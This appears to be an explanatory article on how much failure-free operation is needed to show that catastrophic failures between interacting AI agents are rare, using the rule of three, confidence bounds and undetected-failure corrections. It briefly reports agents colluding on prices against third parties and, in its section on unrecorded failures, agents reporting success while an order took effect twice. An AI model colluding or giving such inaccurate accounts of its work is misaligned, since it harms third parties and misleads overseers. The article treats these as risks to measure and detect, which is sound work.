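# How much failure-free deployment is needed to show that catastrophic failures between AI agents are rare

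## Failure rates, exposure and the argument from a clean record

To argue from a clean record is to infer that a system seldom fails because it has run for a long time without failing. Engineers and managers have argued this way about aircraft, space shuttles and industrial control software, and the statistics involved are old and fairly simple. The argument now comes up for AI agents, which are programs built on AI models that act on somebody's behalf by sending messages, placing orders, running code and spending money. Some now deal with other agents. The payments news outlet PYMNTS reported in *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026) that Mastercard had launched a service in June 2026 through which agents complete transactions among themselves. In July, its *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reported that agents were already negotiating supplier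 contracts and closing deals at scale.

If traffic of this kind runs for years without a catastrophic failure, many people will take that as proof that such failures between agents are rare. Whether it is proof depends on how much operation there was, what counts as a unit of operation, and some assumptions that people seldom state when they cite a clean record.

### Failures between agents

In reliability statistics, a failure is the event an assessment is about. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) uses the word for both fatal crashes and moments when the human driver has to take over. An interaction failure is harm that arises from how two or more AI agents act on one another, even if each works acceptably alone.

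Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, distinguish three kinds of failure according to the agents' goals and whether anyone wants them to cooperate. Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but can't fit their actions together. To demonstrate this, the researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5, a language model now several generations old, on American rules for making way for an emergency vehicle, which send cars to the right. They trained another copy on Indian rules, which send cars to the left. Either rule works if every car follows it, but cars following different rules can block the road. In simulation, the specialised models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The scenes were built around a clash of rules, so they illustrate miscoordination but don't measure how often real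 traffic would fail.

Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome among parties with partly different goals where some other outcome would have left one of them better off and none worse off. Overfishing a lake is an example. In GovSim, a 2024 benchmark in which language models share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution, even the most advanced models prevented collapse in only 54% of runs. Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants, usually at a third party's expense. After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins in markets with two competitors rose by 28%.

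The term "interaction failure" is slightly broader than these three kinds because it also includes plain errors that agents pass to one another. Hammond and colleagues treat those errors separately, attributing them to incompetence or vulnerability rather than goals, and warn that errors acceptable in isolation could compound in a network.

All of these failures are hard to find by examining agents one at a time. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, note that some multi-agent risks do not arise at all when agents operate individually. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, similarly define emergent behaviour as behaviour of a whole system that one cannot deduce from its components, and give the example of a mistake in an AI-run power grid that leads to a widespread blackout. The deployment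 record is therefore appealing largely because it is the only place where the agents have actually interacted.

### An invented example

The example used throughout is invented. Logistics agents from many developers make a billion deals a day over scarce lorry space, rail slots and port berths. The feared failure is a deadlock that halts essential supplies. One agent holds a berth while it waits for a train, the agent with the train is waiting for lorries, and the agent with the lorries is waiting for the berth. Each follows the sensible rule of keeping what it has until the next leg of the journey is secure. If enough agents get stuck this way, food, fuel and medicine stop moving, even though no single agent has malfunctioned.

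Because the agents serve rival firms, this is conflict in the sense above, though it is close to miscoordination, since hardly anyone gains from a standstill. Suppose the network has run for one year, or 365 billion deals, without a lock-up.

### Exposure, failure rate and two simple models

Exposure is the amount of operation in which a failure could have occurred. For example, if transport is so plentiful in spring that no agent ever waits for another, lock-ups cannot occur, so the spring's deals do not count as exposure for lock-ups. Exposure can be measured in miles, hours, deals or system-years. A system-year is one year of operation of a whole connected population of agents. The failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure.

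Estimating a failure rate from a record requires a model of how failures occur, and two models are used most often. The Bernoulli model treats operation as a series of independent trials, each with the same chance *p* of failure. *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* explains it with an urn of white and black balls. Someone draws a ball blindly, notes its colour, puts it back and stirs the urn before drawing again. If a black ball represents a failure, the chance of *n* draws without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and it takes 1/*p* draws on average to get the first black ball.

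This model can apply even to deterministic software, which does the same thing every time it gets the same input, because the inputs vary by chance. Some inputs lead to a wrong result, and operation draws inputs more or less at random, so each run is a draw from the urn. Some critics reject the whole approach. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replied that their examples break the conditions that any Bernoulli process has to meet. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but users still have to check the conditions. One is that the program must start every run from the same initial state, which an agent does not do if it remembers last week's deals.

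The Poisson model is the counterpart for continuous operation. It assumes that failures arrive at a constant rate λ per unit of time and that what happens in one period doesn't affect any other. The chance of no failure during a time *t* is then e^(−λ*t*). Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, stress that both models are memoryless, meaning that if the mean time to failure is 1,000 hours now, it will still be 1,000 hours after another hour without failure. Under either model, a clean run can give an observer reason to revise their estimate of the failure rate, but it doesn't make the system safer or a failure "due".

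When failures are rare, the Bernoulli and Poisson models give nearly the same answers. For 1,000 trials with a 1-in-1,000 chance of failure each, the expected number of failures is one, and the chance of a clean run is 36.77% under the Bernoulli formula and 36.79% under the Poisson formula. For two trials with a 50% chance of failure each, the expected number is still one, but the figures are 25% and 37%. They differ because a Bernoulli trial can fail only once, while the Poisson model allows several failures in the same interval, which almost never happens when failures are rare. The two are still different processes, as the title *No Non-Trivial Poisson Process is at the Same Time a Non-Trivial Bernoulli* states. Converting a chance of failure per deal into a rate per day requires knowing the number of deals per day. If that number doubles and the chance per deal stays the same, the daily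 rate doubles too.

### "Rare" needs a number and a unit

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) calls a side effect "rare" if its frequency is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. The FAA's guidance for American airliners, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), sets much lower limits on failures, and the limits fall as the harm grows. A failure that causes passengers physical distress may have an average probability of about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour. The limit is about 1 in 10 million for a failure that seriously injures or kills a few people, and about 1 in a billion for one that kills several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

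The standard also reflects the volume of use. The FAA defines its strictest category in words too, as a failure that nobody anticipates during the total operational life of all aircraft of a type. A chance of one in a billion per hour roughly meets this definition for a fleet that flies tens of millions of hours, but would not for one that flew a hundred billion.

Agents that make a billion deals a day are in the second position. The table shows what several different probabilities of a lock-up per deal would mean for the invented network.

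| Chance of a lock-up per deal | Expected lock-ups at a billion deals a day |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (the low end of "rare" for a medicine) | 100,000 a day |
| 1 in a billion (the airliner figure, moved from flight hours to deals) | 1 a day |
| 1 in 365 billion | 1 a year |
| 1 in 36.5 trillion | 1 a century |

A developer could truthfully say that fewer than one deal in a hundred billion ends in a lock-up, even if the country runs out of fuel three times a year. The target for a harm on this scale should therefore be a number of failures per year across the whole network. Any per-deal target must then be calculated by dividing that number by the number of deals per year.

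### The argument, premise by premise

Spelled out, the argument from a clean record runs as follows.

1. There has been much operation.
2. Nobody saw a catastrophe in it.
3. The exposures were independent of one another.
4. The count of exposures used the right unit.
5. Future operation will resemble the past.

Therefore catastrophe is rare.

People who cite a clean record usually mention only the amount of operation and the absence of catastrophe. Even the absence needs evidence. Ladkin and Littlewood require perfect detection, which means somebody must have recorded every failure, including those that another failure masked. A nationwide lock-up would be hard to overlook, but a regional one that dispatchers resolved by telephone, or a shortage that everyone blamed on a storm, might never be logged as an interaction failure.

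A billion deals count as a billion pieces of evidence only if they are independent, which is doubtful where the agents share a market or an underlying model. The invented network's record covers 365 billion deals but only one system-year, and since a lock-up affects the whole network rather than a single deal, it is at least unclear that the number of deals is the relevant figure. The network will also change. PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) reports that rival AI companies are working together on protocols through which their agents can communicate. If they succeed, agents that have never met will start to deal with one another, and last year's record contains none of those deals.

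A case that Ladkin and Littlewood describe shows how the argument from a clean record can fail even when the record is long. A client wants to use an existing operating system in a critical role and has detailed logs of about 100 million hours without failure of the function in question, well above what the standard tables ask for. Ladkin and Littlewood object that hours are the wrong thing to count. They argue that the only plausible trial is a whole run from start-up to shut-down, including the order and timing of every input, and that hardly any such run will ever have occurred twice. The figures would carry over only if the new use had exactly the same distribution of inputs, and they do not see how anyone could demonstrate that.

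### Rare, and shown to be rare

A failure can be rare even if no one can show that it is. The lock-up might happen only once in a thousand years, but one clean year could not establish that. The lack of proof would not be a reason to think lock-ups are common.

Before the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, officials had repeatedly treated the success of earlier flights as evidence that the next would be safe. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman compared this to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette. He reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, one could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

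Challenger broke up on the programme's 25th flight. Twenty-four clean flights in a row were almost certain on the managers' estimate of the risk, and still 79% likely on the engineers' estimate, which was a thousand times higher. The record before the accident therefore hardly favoured one estimate over the other. (Other evidence did support the engineers, since hot gas had been eroding the seals on earlier flights.) A clean first year would be similarly weak evidence about the invented network. The chance of one is 99% if lock-ups come once a century on average, 90% if they come once a decade, and 61% if they come every other year.

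A clean record can give an upper confidence bound, a limit computed from the data by a method that falls below the true rate in at most a stated share of cases, usually 5%. For a record without failures, Zhao and colleagues explain that if the true rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. One can claim a 95% chance that the rate lies below the bound only after adding a prior, a probability distribution for what one believed about the rate before counting the record. Specialists also blur this distinction. Ladkin and Littlewood describe 95% confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the software meets its requirement, which is the reading that needs a prior. For *n* independent exposures without a failure, the 95% bound on the chance of failure per exposure is about 3/*n*.

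## The rule of three and what zero failures show

### Where the three comes from

After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound is the failure probability at which *n* trials would have only a 5% chance of producing no failures.

Under the Bernoulli model the calculation has four steps.

1. Set the chance of a clean record equal to 5%: (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.
2. Take natural logarithms of both sides: *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 = −2.996.
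3. For small *p*, replace ln(1 − *p*) with −*p*. (At *p* = 0.01 the logarithm is −0.01005, so little changes.)
4. Divide by −*n*: *p* = 2.996/*n*, or about 3/*n*.

The approximation is good even for fairly short records. According to ASTM's *Standard Practice for Setting an Upper Confidence Bound for a Fraction* (2009, reapproved 2023), the exact bound after 20 clean trials is 13.9%, compared with 15% from the rule. After 1,000 trials the figures are 0.299% and 0.3%. The Poisson model gives the same constant without step 3, since e^(−λ*t*) = 0.05 when λ*t* = 3.00.

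The three in the rule is an expected number of failures, because a system with a failure probability of 3/*n* would fail three times, on average, in *n* trials. To rule out a given failure rate with 95% confidence, one therefore has to run the system long enough to expect three failures at that rate, and see none.

| Failure probability to rule out | Clean trials needed, 95% confidence | Clean trials needed, 99% confidence | Trials needed at 95% if one of them fails |
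|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 | 474 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 47,400 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 474,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.6 million | 4.74 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 46 million | 47.4 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 460 million | 474 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 4.74 billion |

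A laboratory can do enough runs for the upper rows. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate computer networks, uses the rule to plan its experiments. Claiming that an agent does damage in fewer than 1% of runs takes a few hundred runs without damage in each test condition. The lower rows require mass deployment. The invented logistics network, with a billion deals a day, could rule out a lock-up probability of one in a billion per deal after three days without a lock-up, provided the deals were independent.

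A low rate per deal can still mean frequent lock-ups. At a billion deals a day, a rate of one in a billion would mean an average of one lock-up a day. After a full year without a lock-up, the upper bound is 3 in 365 billion per deal. Over 365 billion deals a year, that allows up to three lock-ups a year, the same bound we get by ignoring the deals and counting one clean year. To bring the bound down to one lock-up a century, the network would have to run for 300 clean years at its present size.

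### Other confidence levels, and records with a few failures

The same derivation works for other confidence levels. For 99% confidence, the chance of a clean record is set to 1% instead of 5%, and the constant becomes 4.61. The constant is 2.30 for 90% confidence and 0.69 for 50%. The same clean year supports a bound of 0.7 lock-ups a year with 50% confidence, 3 with 95% and 4.6 with 99%. ASTM treats all such pairs of bound and confidence level as part of the conclusion and mentions a suggestion to report several together.

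Asking for 95% confidence is a little odd when the failure in question is supposed to be extremely rare. Scholz (2007), in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial, Poisson and Hypergeometric Distributions*, points out that the user of a bound takes two risks: the failure probability itself and the chance that the bound is wrong. Someone who certifies a one-in-a-billion failure probability with 95% confidence accepts a 5% chance of a wrong bound, which is far larger than the probability being certified. Scholz knew of no research on how to balance the two risks. Raising the confidence at least requires only a moderate increase in testing, since 99.9% takes 2.3 times as many failure-free trials as 95%.

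The constant is larger when the record contains failures. For one failure, it is the expected number of failures *m* at which the chance of seeing at most one is 5%. Solving e^(−*m*)(1 + *m*) = 0.05 under the Poisson model gives 4.74, so one failure raises the bound by 58% compared with zero failures. *Confidence limits for the expectation of a Poisson random variable* lists constants of 6.30 for two failures and 7.75 for three.

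All these constants are one-sided, so the whole 5% allowance for error goes to the possibility that the true rate is above the bound. A two-sided interval also has a lower limit and allows 2.5% for error at each end, which raises the upper constants to 3.69, 5.57, 7.22 and 8.77 for zero to three failures. This is why Bland, in *Detecting a single event*, asks for 350 clean cases to show a rate below 1%, while the rule of three gives 300. With zero failures, however, the lower limit is zero, and the true rate cannot be below that. Breitung and Maes (2015), in *Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data*, object that the two-sided interval is then wider than necessary. Someone who only needs an upper bound on the failure rate should use the one-sided figure and state that it is one-sided.

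### Contrast agents and keyhole surgery

The rule became popular through medicine. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, traces the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. Most later writers, however, cite Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 article *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, which is about the "zero numerator", a report in which none of *n* patients had the feared complication.

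Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, retell an example in which radiologists have long used a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A report on a new agent describes 167 patients, none of whom had the reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the known risk of the old agent. If the new agent were exactly as risky as the old one, there would be a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients. If it were ten times as risky, the chance would still be 8%. It would take 2,000 patients without a reaction to show with 95% confidence that the new agent is no riskier than the old one.

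*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, by Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) at the University of Cologne, reminded surgeons of the rule. Keyhole surgery was spreading quickly, and some surgeons were reporting series of operations with no deaths or even no complications. The paper looked at well-known published series of appendix and gall bladder removals for the accident that worried surgeons most, a major blood vessel injury that causes death or the loss of a limb. No series reported one, but the upper bounds on the risk ranged from 0.4% in one series to 12% in another, which by the rule correspond to about 750 and 25 operations. The paper called it premature or even irresponsible to declare keyhole surgery the "method of choice" based on a single series.

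### What the bound does not mean

Eypasch and colleagues warn that a small series has a high bound because it is small. The Cologne figures therefore don't show that one hospital's patients ran thirty times the risk of another's. An operation that never injured anyone would still have a bound of 12% after 25 patients. Likewise, the invented network would have a bound of three lock-ups a year even if it could never lock up.

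When a side effect comes to light only after a drug is on sale, regulatory guidance is for companies to use the rule of three to assign it a frequency. If 1,500 patients took part in the trials and none had the side effect, the rule gives 1 in 500, which is too frequent for the EMA's "rare" category however rarely the effect really occurs. The drug-safety review acknowledges that this method can make side effects that were not observed in trials look more frequent than they are.

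The true failure probability can exceed the bound of 3/*n*, although Eypasch and colleagues use the phrase "maximum risk". A system with a failure probability of 4.6/*n* would still have no failures in *n* trials about one time in a hundred.

Without a prior, the 95% describes the method's long-run reliability, not the probability that the bound is correct for this particular system. Scholz shows that this reliability depends on the true failure rate. After *n* trials, the lowest bound the method can give is about 3/*n*, when there are zero failures, so the bound is never wrong if the true rate is below that. If the true rate is higher, the bound is wrong in up to 5% of cases. ASTM's standard uses both interpretations of confidence. Its definitions apply confidence to the long run of repeated samples and not to any particular interval, but a later section describes it as the probability that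 the unknown value is no higher than the bound.

### When a decision needs a single number

A bound is also a poor best guess of the failure probability. The usual estimate is the number of failures divided by the number of trials, which is zero after a clean record. Few people want to use zero in a risk calculation, though some do. Breitung and Maes describe a 2013 Canadian broadcast in which a supporter of a gas pipeline called the safety of a set of its joints "absolute" because nobody had ever reported a failure there.

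Statisticians have proposed several estimates of the failure probability between zero and 3/*n*. Assuming that the next trial will be the first failure gives 1/(*n* + 1). Treating every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand, then taking the average after the clean record, gives 1/(*n* + 2). People who test explosives use an estimate that Razzaghi attributes to Bailey, which is the failure probability at which a clean record would have had a 50% chance. Quigley and Revie (2011), in *Estimating the Probability of Rare Events*, call the standard methods "unduly pessimistic" and arrive at about 2/(5*n*) by minimising the largest expected error in predicting whether another sample of the same size would do as well.

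| Estimate after *n* clean trials | Value for *n* = 1,000 | Chance of a clean record if this were the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 2/(5*n*) | 1 in 2,500 | 67% |
| 1 − 0.5^(1/*n*) | 1 in 1,443 | 50% |
| 1/(*n* + 2) | 1 in 1,002 | 37% |
| 1/(*n* + 1) | 1 in 1,001 | 37% |
| 3/*n* | 1 in 333 | 5% |

Every row uses the same record. As the last column shows, choosing among these numbers largely means deciding how surprising one is willing to let that record be.

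Quigley, Revie and Dawson (2013), in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, argue that hospitals should estimate risk as 2/(5*n*) after seeing no events in *n* cases. In one example, a national audit finds that 1 in 100 deaths from sepsis was avoidable. A hospital changes how it manages such patients and then sees no avoidable deaths among 50. The rule of three gives a bound of 6%, so the hospital can't claim an improvement, while their formula gives 0.8%. In another example, staff make two serious errors in placing 500 feeding tubes, a rate of 0.4%. The hospital then has a radiology consultant check every X-ray, and the next 125 tubes cause no trouble. The rule gives 2.4% and their formula 0.32%. They conclude that both changes reduced the risk, and that the rule of three would require too much data to show this.

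They also complain that combining bounds compounds the pessimism, and they are right about this. Suppose ten independent components have each run for *n* trials without failing, and a machine stops if any one of them fails. Adding the ten separate bounds of 3/*n* gives a bound of 30/*n* for the machine. But if the machine's total failure rate were 3/*n*, the chance that all ten records were clean would be only 5%, so the same data support a bound of 3/*n*, which is ten times lower.

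A cautious figure at one step of a calculation can also make the result less cautious. The newborn daughter of Smith, one of the three statisticians who retold the contrast-agent example, was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule's bound of 3/13,000 as the test's false-positive rate gives a chance of under 2% that she had the disorder, while a rate of zero would make the disorder certain. Winkler and colleagues preferred an estimate of 1 in 14,000, which drew on medical experts' knowledge as well as the record, and got 5.3%, so the cautious bound had made her illness look less likely.

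So 3/*n* is the wrong number to put into a calculation of expected harm, but 2/(5*n*) can't show that a hospital has improved. If the new sepsis procedure had changed nothing, and the risk was still 1 in 100, the chance of no avoidable deaths among 50 patients would have been 61%. The figure for the feeding tubes is also 61%. Under the Strathclyde formula, a hospital that started with a 1% risk would appear to have improved after 41 patients without a failure, and about two-thirds of hospitals that had changed nothing would get that far. A decision-maker may well have to act on a best guess, but the 3/*n* bound is meant for claims that a record *proves* a failure to be rare.

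### Safe systems that fail the test

The complaint about excessive data is stronger when the rule serves as an entry test. Suppose a regulator sets a limit *p* on the failure probability, requires 3/*p* trials and rejects any system that fails even once. This test can pass a system that is too dangerous or reject one that is safe enough.

The rule of three limits the chance of approving a system that is too dangerous, but not the chance of holding back a safe one. A system at the limit would have three failures on average during the test, so it has a 5% chance of having none and passing. A system twice as dangerous passes about 0.2% of the time. But a system twice as safe as required passes only 22% of the time, and one ten times safer passes 74% of the time, so the regulator would still hold it back about a quarter of the time. A developer who wants a 97% chance of passing needs a system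 a hundred times safer than the limit.

One remedy is a longer test that tolerates some failures.

| Failures allowed | Trials required | Pass rate exactly at the limit | Pass rate when ten times safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/*p* | 5% | 74% |
| 1 | 4.74/*p* | 5% | 92% |
| 2 | 6.30/*p* | 5% | 97% |
| 3 | 7.75/*p* | 5% | 99% |

A test plan that allows some failures works well when each failure is minor, such as a rejected payment. A government is very unlikely to adopt a plan for the logistics network that allows a pass after one national lock-up. For catastrophes, the zero-failure test is therefore the only one available in practice, even though safe systems will sometimes fail it.

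The regulator also has to fix the number of allowed failures in advance. If it plans for none but extends the test from 3/*p* to 4.74/*p* trials after seeing one, a system at the limit passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Unlimited retries are worse, because a developer who reruns the zero-failure test on such a system without changing the software has a better than even chance of a pass within 14 attempts.

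### Failures that nobody recorded

Everything so far assumes that if no failures were recorded, none occurred. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking of any study that reports zero events how many patients the researchers followed, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for events.

If observers recognise a share *d* of failures, each trial has probability *pd* of producing a recorded failure. A clean record limits *pd* to 3/*n*, so the bound on the true failure probability *p* is 3/(*nd*). If observers recognise half of all failures, the bound doubles. If *d* is unknown, the record gives no bound on *p*, because a monitoring system that never recognises a failure always produces a clean record.

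ASTM regards a miss rate below 20% as not too serious. In its example, showing with 98% confidence that plastic tubing has at most one blemish per 100 feet requires examining 390 feet if the inspector misses nothing, and 489 feet if the inspector misses a fifth of the blemishes.

Real organisations can do much worse. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) checked whether hospitals' own reporting systems had captured known cases of harm to patients. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (HHS OIG, 2025) found that they had missed half, often because staff used a narrow definition of harm. An earlier HHS OIG review, in 2012, put the share missed at 86%. If only 14% of failures are detected, the rule of three's upper bound on the failure rate after n trials with no recorded failures rises from 3/n to about 21/n.

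Even when software agents leave detailed logs, someone has to decide what counts as a failure. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes tests that grade each run twice. The ordinary evaluator checks whether the agent reached the required end state, and an extended grader also reads the databases, the agent's messages and its calls to other programs. A run can pass the ordinary check and still contain a failure, for example when an agent repeats an order that had already gone through and it takes effect twice. In the logistics network, a double booking like this would tie up an unneeded berth while both agents reported a successful deal.

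False alarms cause the opposite problem. If inspectors wrongly flag 10% of good items, a run of 400 clean results is practically impossible, so ASTM recommends verifying every apparent failure. That is sensible, but verifiers can explain away real failures, and each one they explain away lowers *d*.

ASTM keeps *d* high by mixing real defects in among the items at random and checking that the inspectors record them. The network's operators could stage small, harmless deadlocks and count how many their staff log. If the staff caught one in five, the year with no recorded lock-ups would support a bound of 15 lock-ups a year instead of three. The bound would need to be higher still if staged deadlocks were easier to spot than real ones.

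## RAND's estimate for self-driving cars and the record since

Two researchers calculated how much driving would be needed to support a claim about the safety of self-driving cars, and a company has since done much of that driving. In early 2016 Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had 55 cars. From 2009 to 2015 its cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode and had 11 crashes, none of them fatal. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on their roads in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. At that rate one would expect 0.014 deaths in 1.3 million miles, so the lack of deaths in Google's record was almost no evidence that its cars were safe.

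That year, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how many miles would be enough. The answer depends on what one wants to show, so they worked through three possibilities.

### From 275 million miles to 11 billion

The least demanding claim is that self-driving cars' death rate is no higher than the rate for human driving, based on a record without any deaths. The required distance follows from the rule of three, with miles as the trials. Dividing 3 by the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock imagined a fleet of 100 cars, larger than any they knew of, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. The fleet would cover about 22 million miles a year and take 12.5 years to reach 275 million.

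Any real fleet will eventually have a death, so they also asked how many miles it would take to estimate the death rate to within 20%. Chance makes a count of *x* deaths vary by about √*x*, or 1/√*x* of the count. A 95% interval therefore extends 1.96/√*x* of the count in each direction, and setting that equal to 0.2 gives *x* = 96. At the human rate, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the imaginary fleet. The required number of deaths is the same at any death rate, so a safer car takes longer to reach it.

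Finally, RAND calculated how many miles the cars would have to drive to show that they are safer than human drivers. If *H* is the human rate and λ is the cars' rate, the number of miles is *n* = λ × (1.645/(*H* − λ))², where 1.645 is the one-sided counterpart of 1.96. For cars that are 20% safer, with 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles, this gives 5 billion miles.

Even 5 billion miles would often be too few. Over that distance, human drivers would cause an average of 54 deaths, and the safer cars 43. The cars pass the test only if their death count plus 1.645 times its square root is below 54, which allows at most 43 deaths. Since 43 is also their average, they would fail about half the time by chance. The test's power, meaning its chance of detecting a real improvement, is therefore 50%. Kalra and Paddock considered a missed improvement less worrying than a false pass, but still serious,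 because it could keep safer cars off the road.

For 80% power, 1.645 in the formula becomes 1.645 + 0.842, and the required distance rises to 11.3 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would average 124 deaths and the safer cars 99. The safer cars pass the test if they have no more than about 107 deaths, which would happen about four times in five. The hypothetical fleet would need 518 years to drive that far.

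Injuries and crashes are much more common, and the required miles fall in proportion.

| What the miles should show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than humans, 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

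The imaginary fleet could show a 20% improvement in crashes in three years and in injuries in about seven.

### Small improvements and a moving benchmark

If *A* is the improvement as a fraction of the human rate, the last formula simplifies to *n* = 6.19 × (1 − *A*)/(*A*² × *H*). Because *A* is squared, halving the improvement roughly quadruples the miles needed, and they grow without limit as the cars' rate approaches the human rate. Kalra and Paddock called the figure for a 5% improvement "almost ludicrous", at 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years for the fleet.

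Large improvements take far fewer miles to demonstrate, but the formula doesn't work for them because it uses a normal approximation that Kalra and Paddock recommend only when one expects more than 30 failures. For cars that are 90% safer than humans, it gives 70 million miles, which is too few, because even a record with no deaths must cover 275 million. An exact Poisson calculation gives 435 million miles for a test that allows one death, and cars that safe would pass it 92% of the time. Demonstrating a 20% improvement takes 26 times as many miles.

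Kalra and Paddock called their figures optimistic because they had treated the human rate as known exactly. They said the rate is uncertain because a single year's deaths give only an estimate of it, many injuries and crashes go unreported, and it changes over time.

The first reason matters little in practice, because with 32,719 deaths the random error in the human rate is only about 0.6%. Using 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million of its own miles, Waymo similarly reports that extra human miles barely change the result once the human benchmark covers more than 100 million miles. The other two reasons matter more, because more driving does not fix them. The human death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a car 20% safer than the drivers of 1994 would have been more dangerous than the drivers of 2013.

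Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving alone before releasing them. They recommended simulation and other kinds of testing, pilot schemes, and regulations that change as evidence comes in.

### Waymo's first 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Only about 50 million of those miles were driven before 2025. In June, Waymo (2026) said its cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, they drive as far in six weeks as RAND's imaginary fleet would in a year, and their total would have passed 275 million miles in early July.

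Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same cities, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The counts below follow from the differences and percentages it publishes.

| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
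| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

Waymo (2026) gave the same estimate of 841 fewer injury crashes in its announcement of 24 September, rounding the distance driven to 270 million miles. The announcement uses the same data, so it confirms the figures but is not independent evidence for them.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund, published its own study in July. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) started with 1,692 crash reports that companies had filed with the federal government between 2021 and 2024. The researchers removed many duplicates, along with incidents that weren't really crashes, such as a car scraping its underside as it turned into a car park. They read the remaining 736 descriptions and kept the 159 in which they judged that a reasonable person would have called the police. Of these,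 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

Those 64 crashes in about 50 million miles come to 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas (95% interval 60% to 75%). The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human one, but it was based on just two crashes. For crashes with injuries, the overall reduction was 81%, almost the same as in Waymo's own analysis.

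The study is not completely independent of Waymo, which supplied the mileage and most of the crash descriptions. Deciding what a reasonable person would report is also subjective, though the researchers counted every "maybe" as a crash, which works against Waymo. In addition, 31 of the 64 cars were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo makes the good point that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes. Two different methods gave such similar results that it is hard to doubt that Waymo's cars injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do in the same cities.

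### The same miles, counted in deaths

The evidence on deaths is much thinner. At RAND's benchmark, the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, one would expect 2.96 deaths in 271.3 million miles. If there had been none, the 95% upper bound would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, still slightly above the human rate.

Two fatal crashes involving driverless Waymo cars appear in the public record up to June 2026. The first happened in San Francisco in January 2025, and NBC Bay Area described it as the first fatal crash to involve a driverless car. According to Waymo's report to the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA (2025), its car was standing still. The second happened in Tempe, Arizona, that September. According to Waymo's report to NHTSA, its car was slowing down for a right turn and giving way to a pedestrian. A motorcyclist ran into the back of it, landed in the path of another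 car and died in hospital, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*.

With two events, the constant in the bound rises from 3.00 to 6.30, which raises the bound to 2.32 per 100 million miles, more than twice RAND's benchmark. If Waymo's cars were exactly as dangerous as the average American driver, they would have had a 43% chance of two or fewer fatal crashes.

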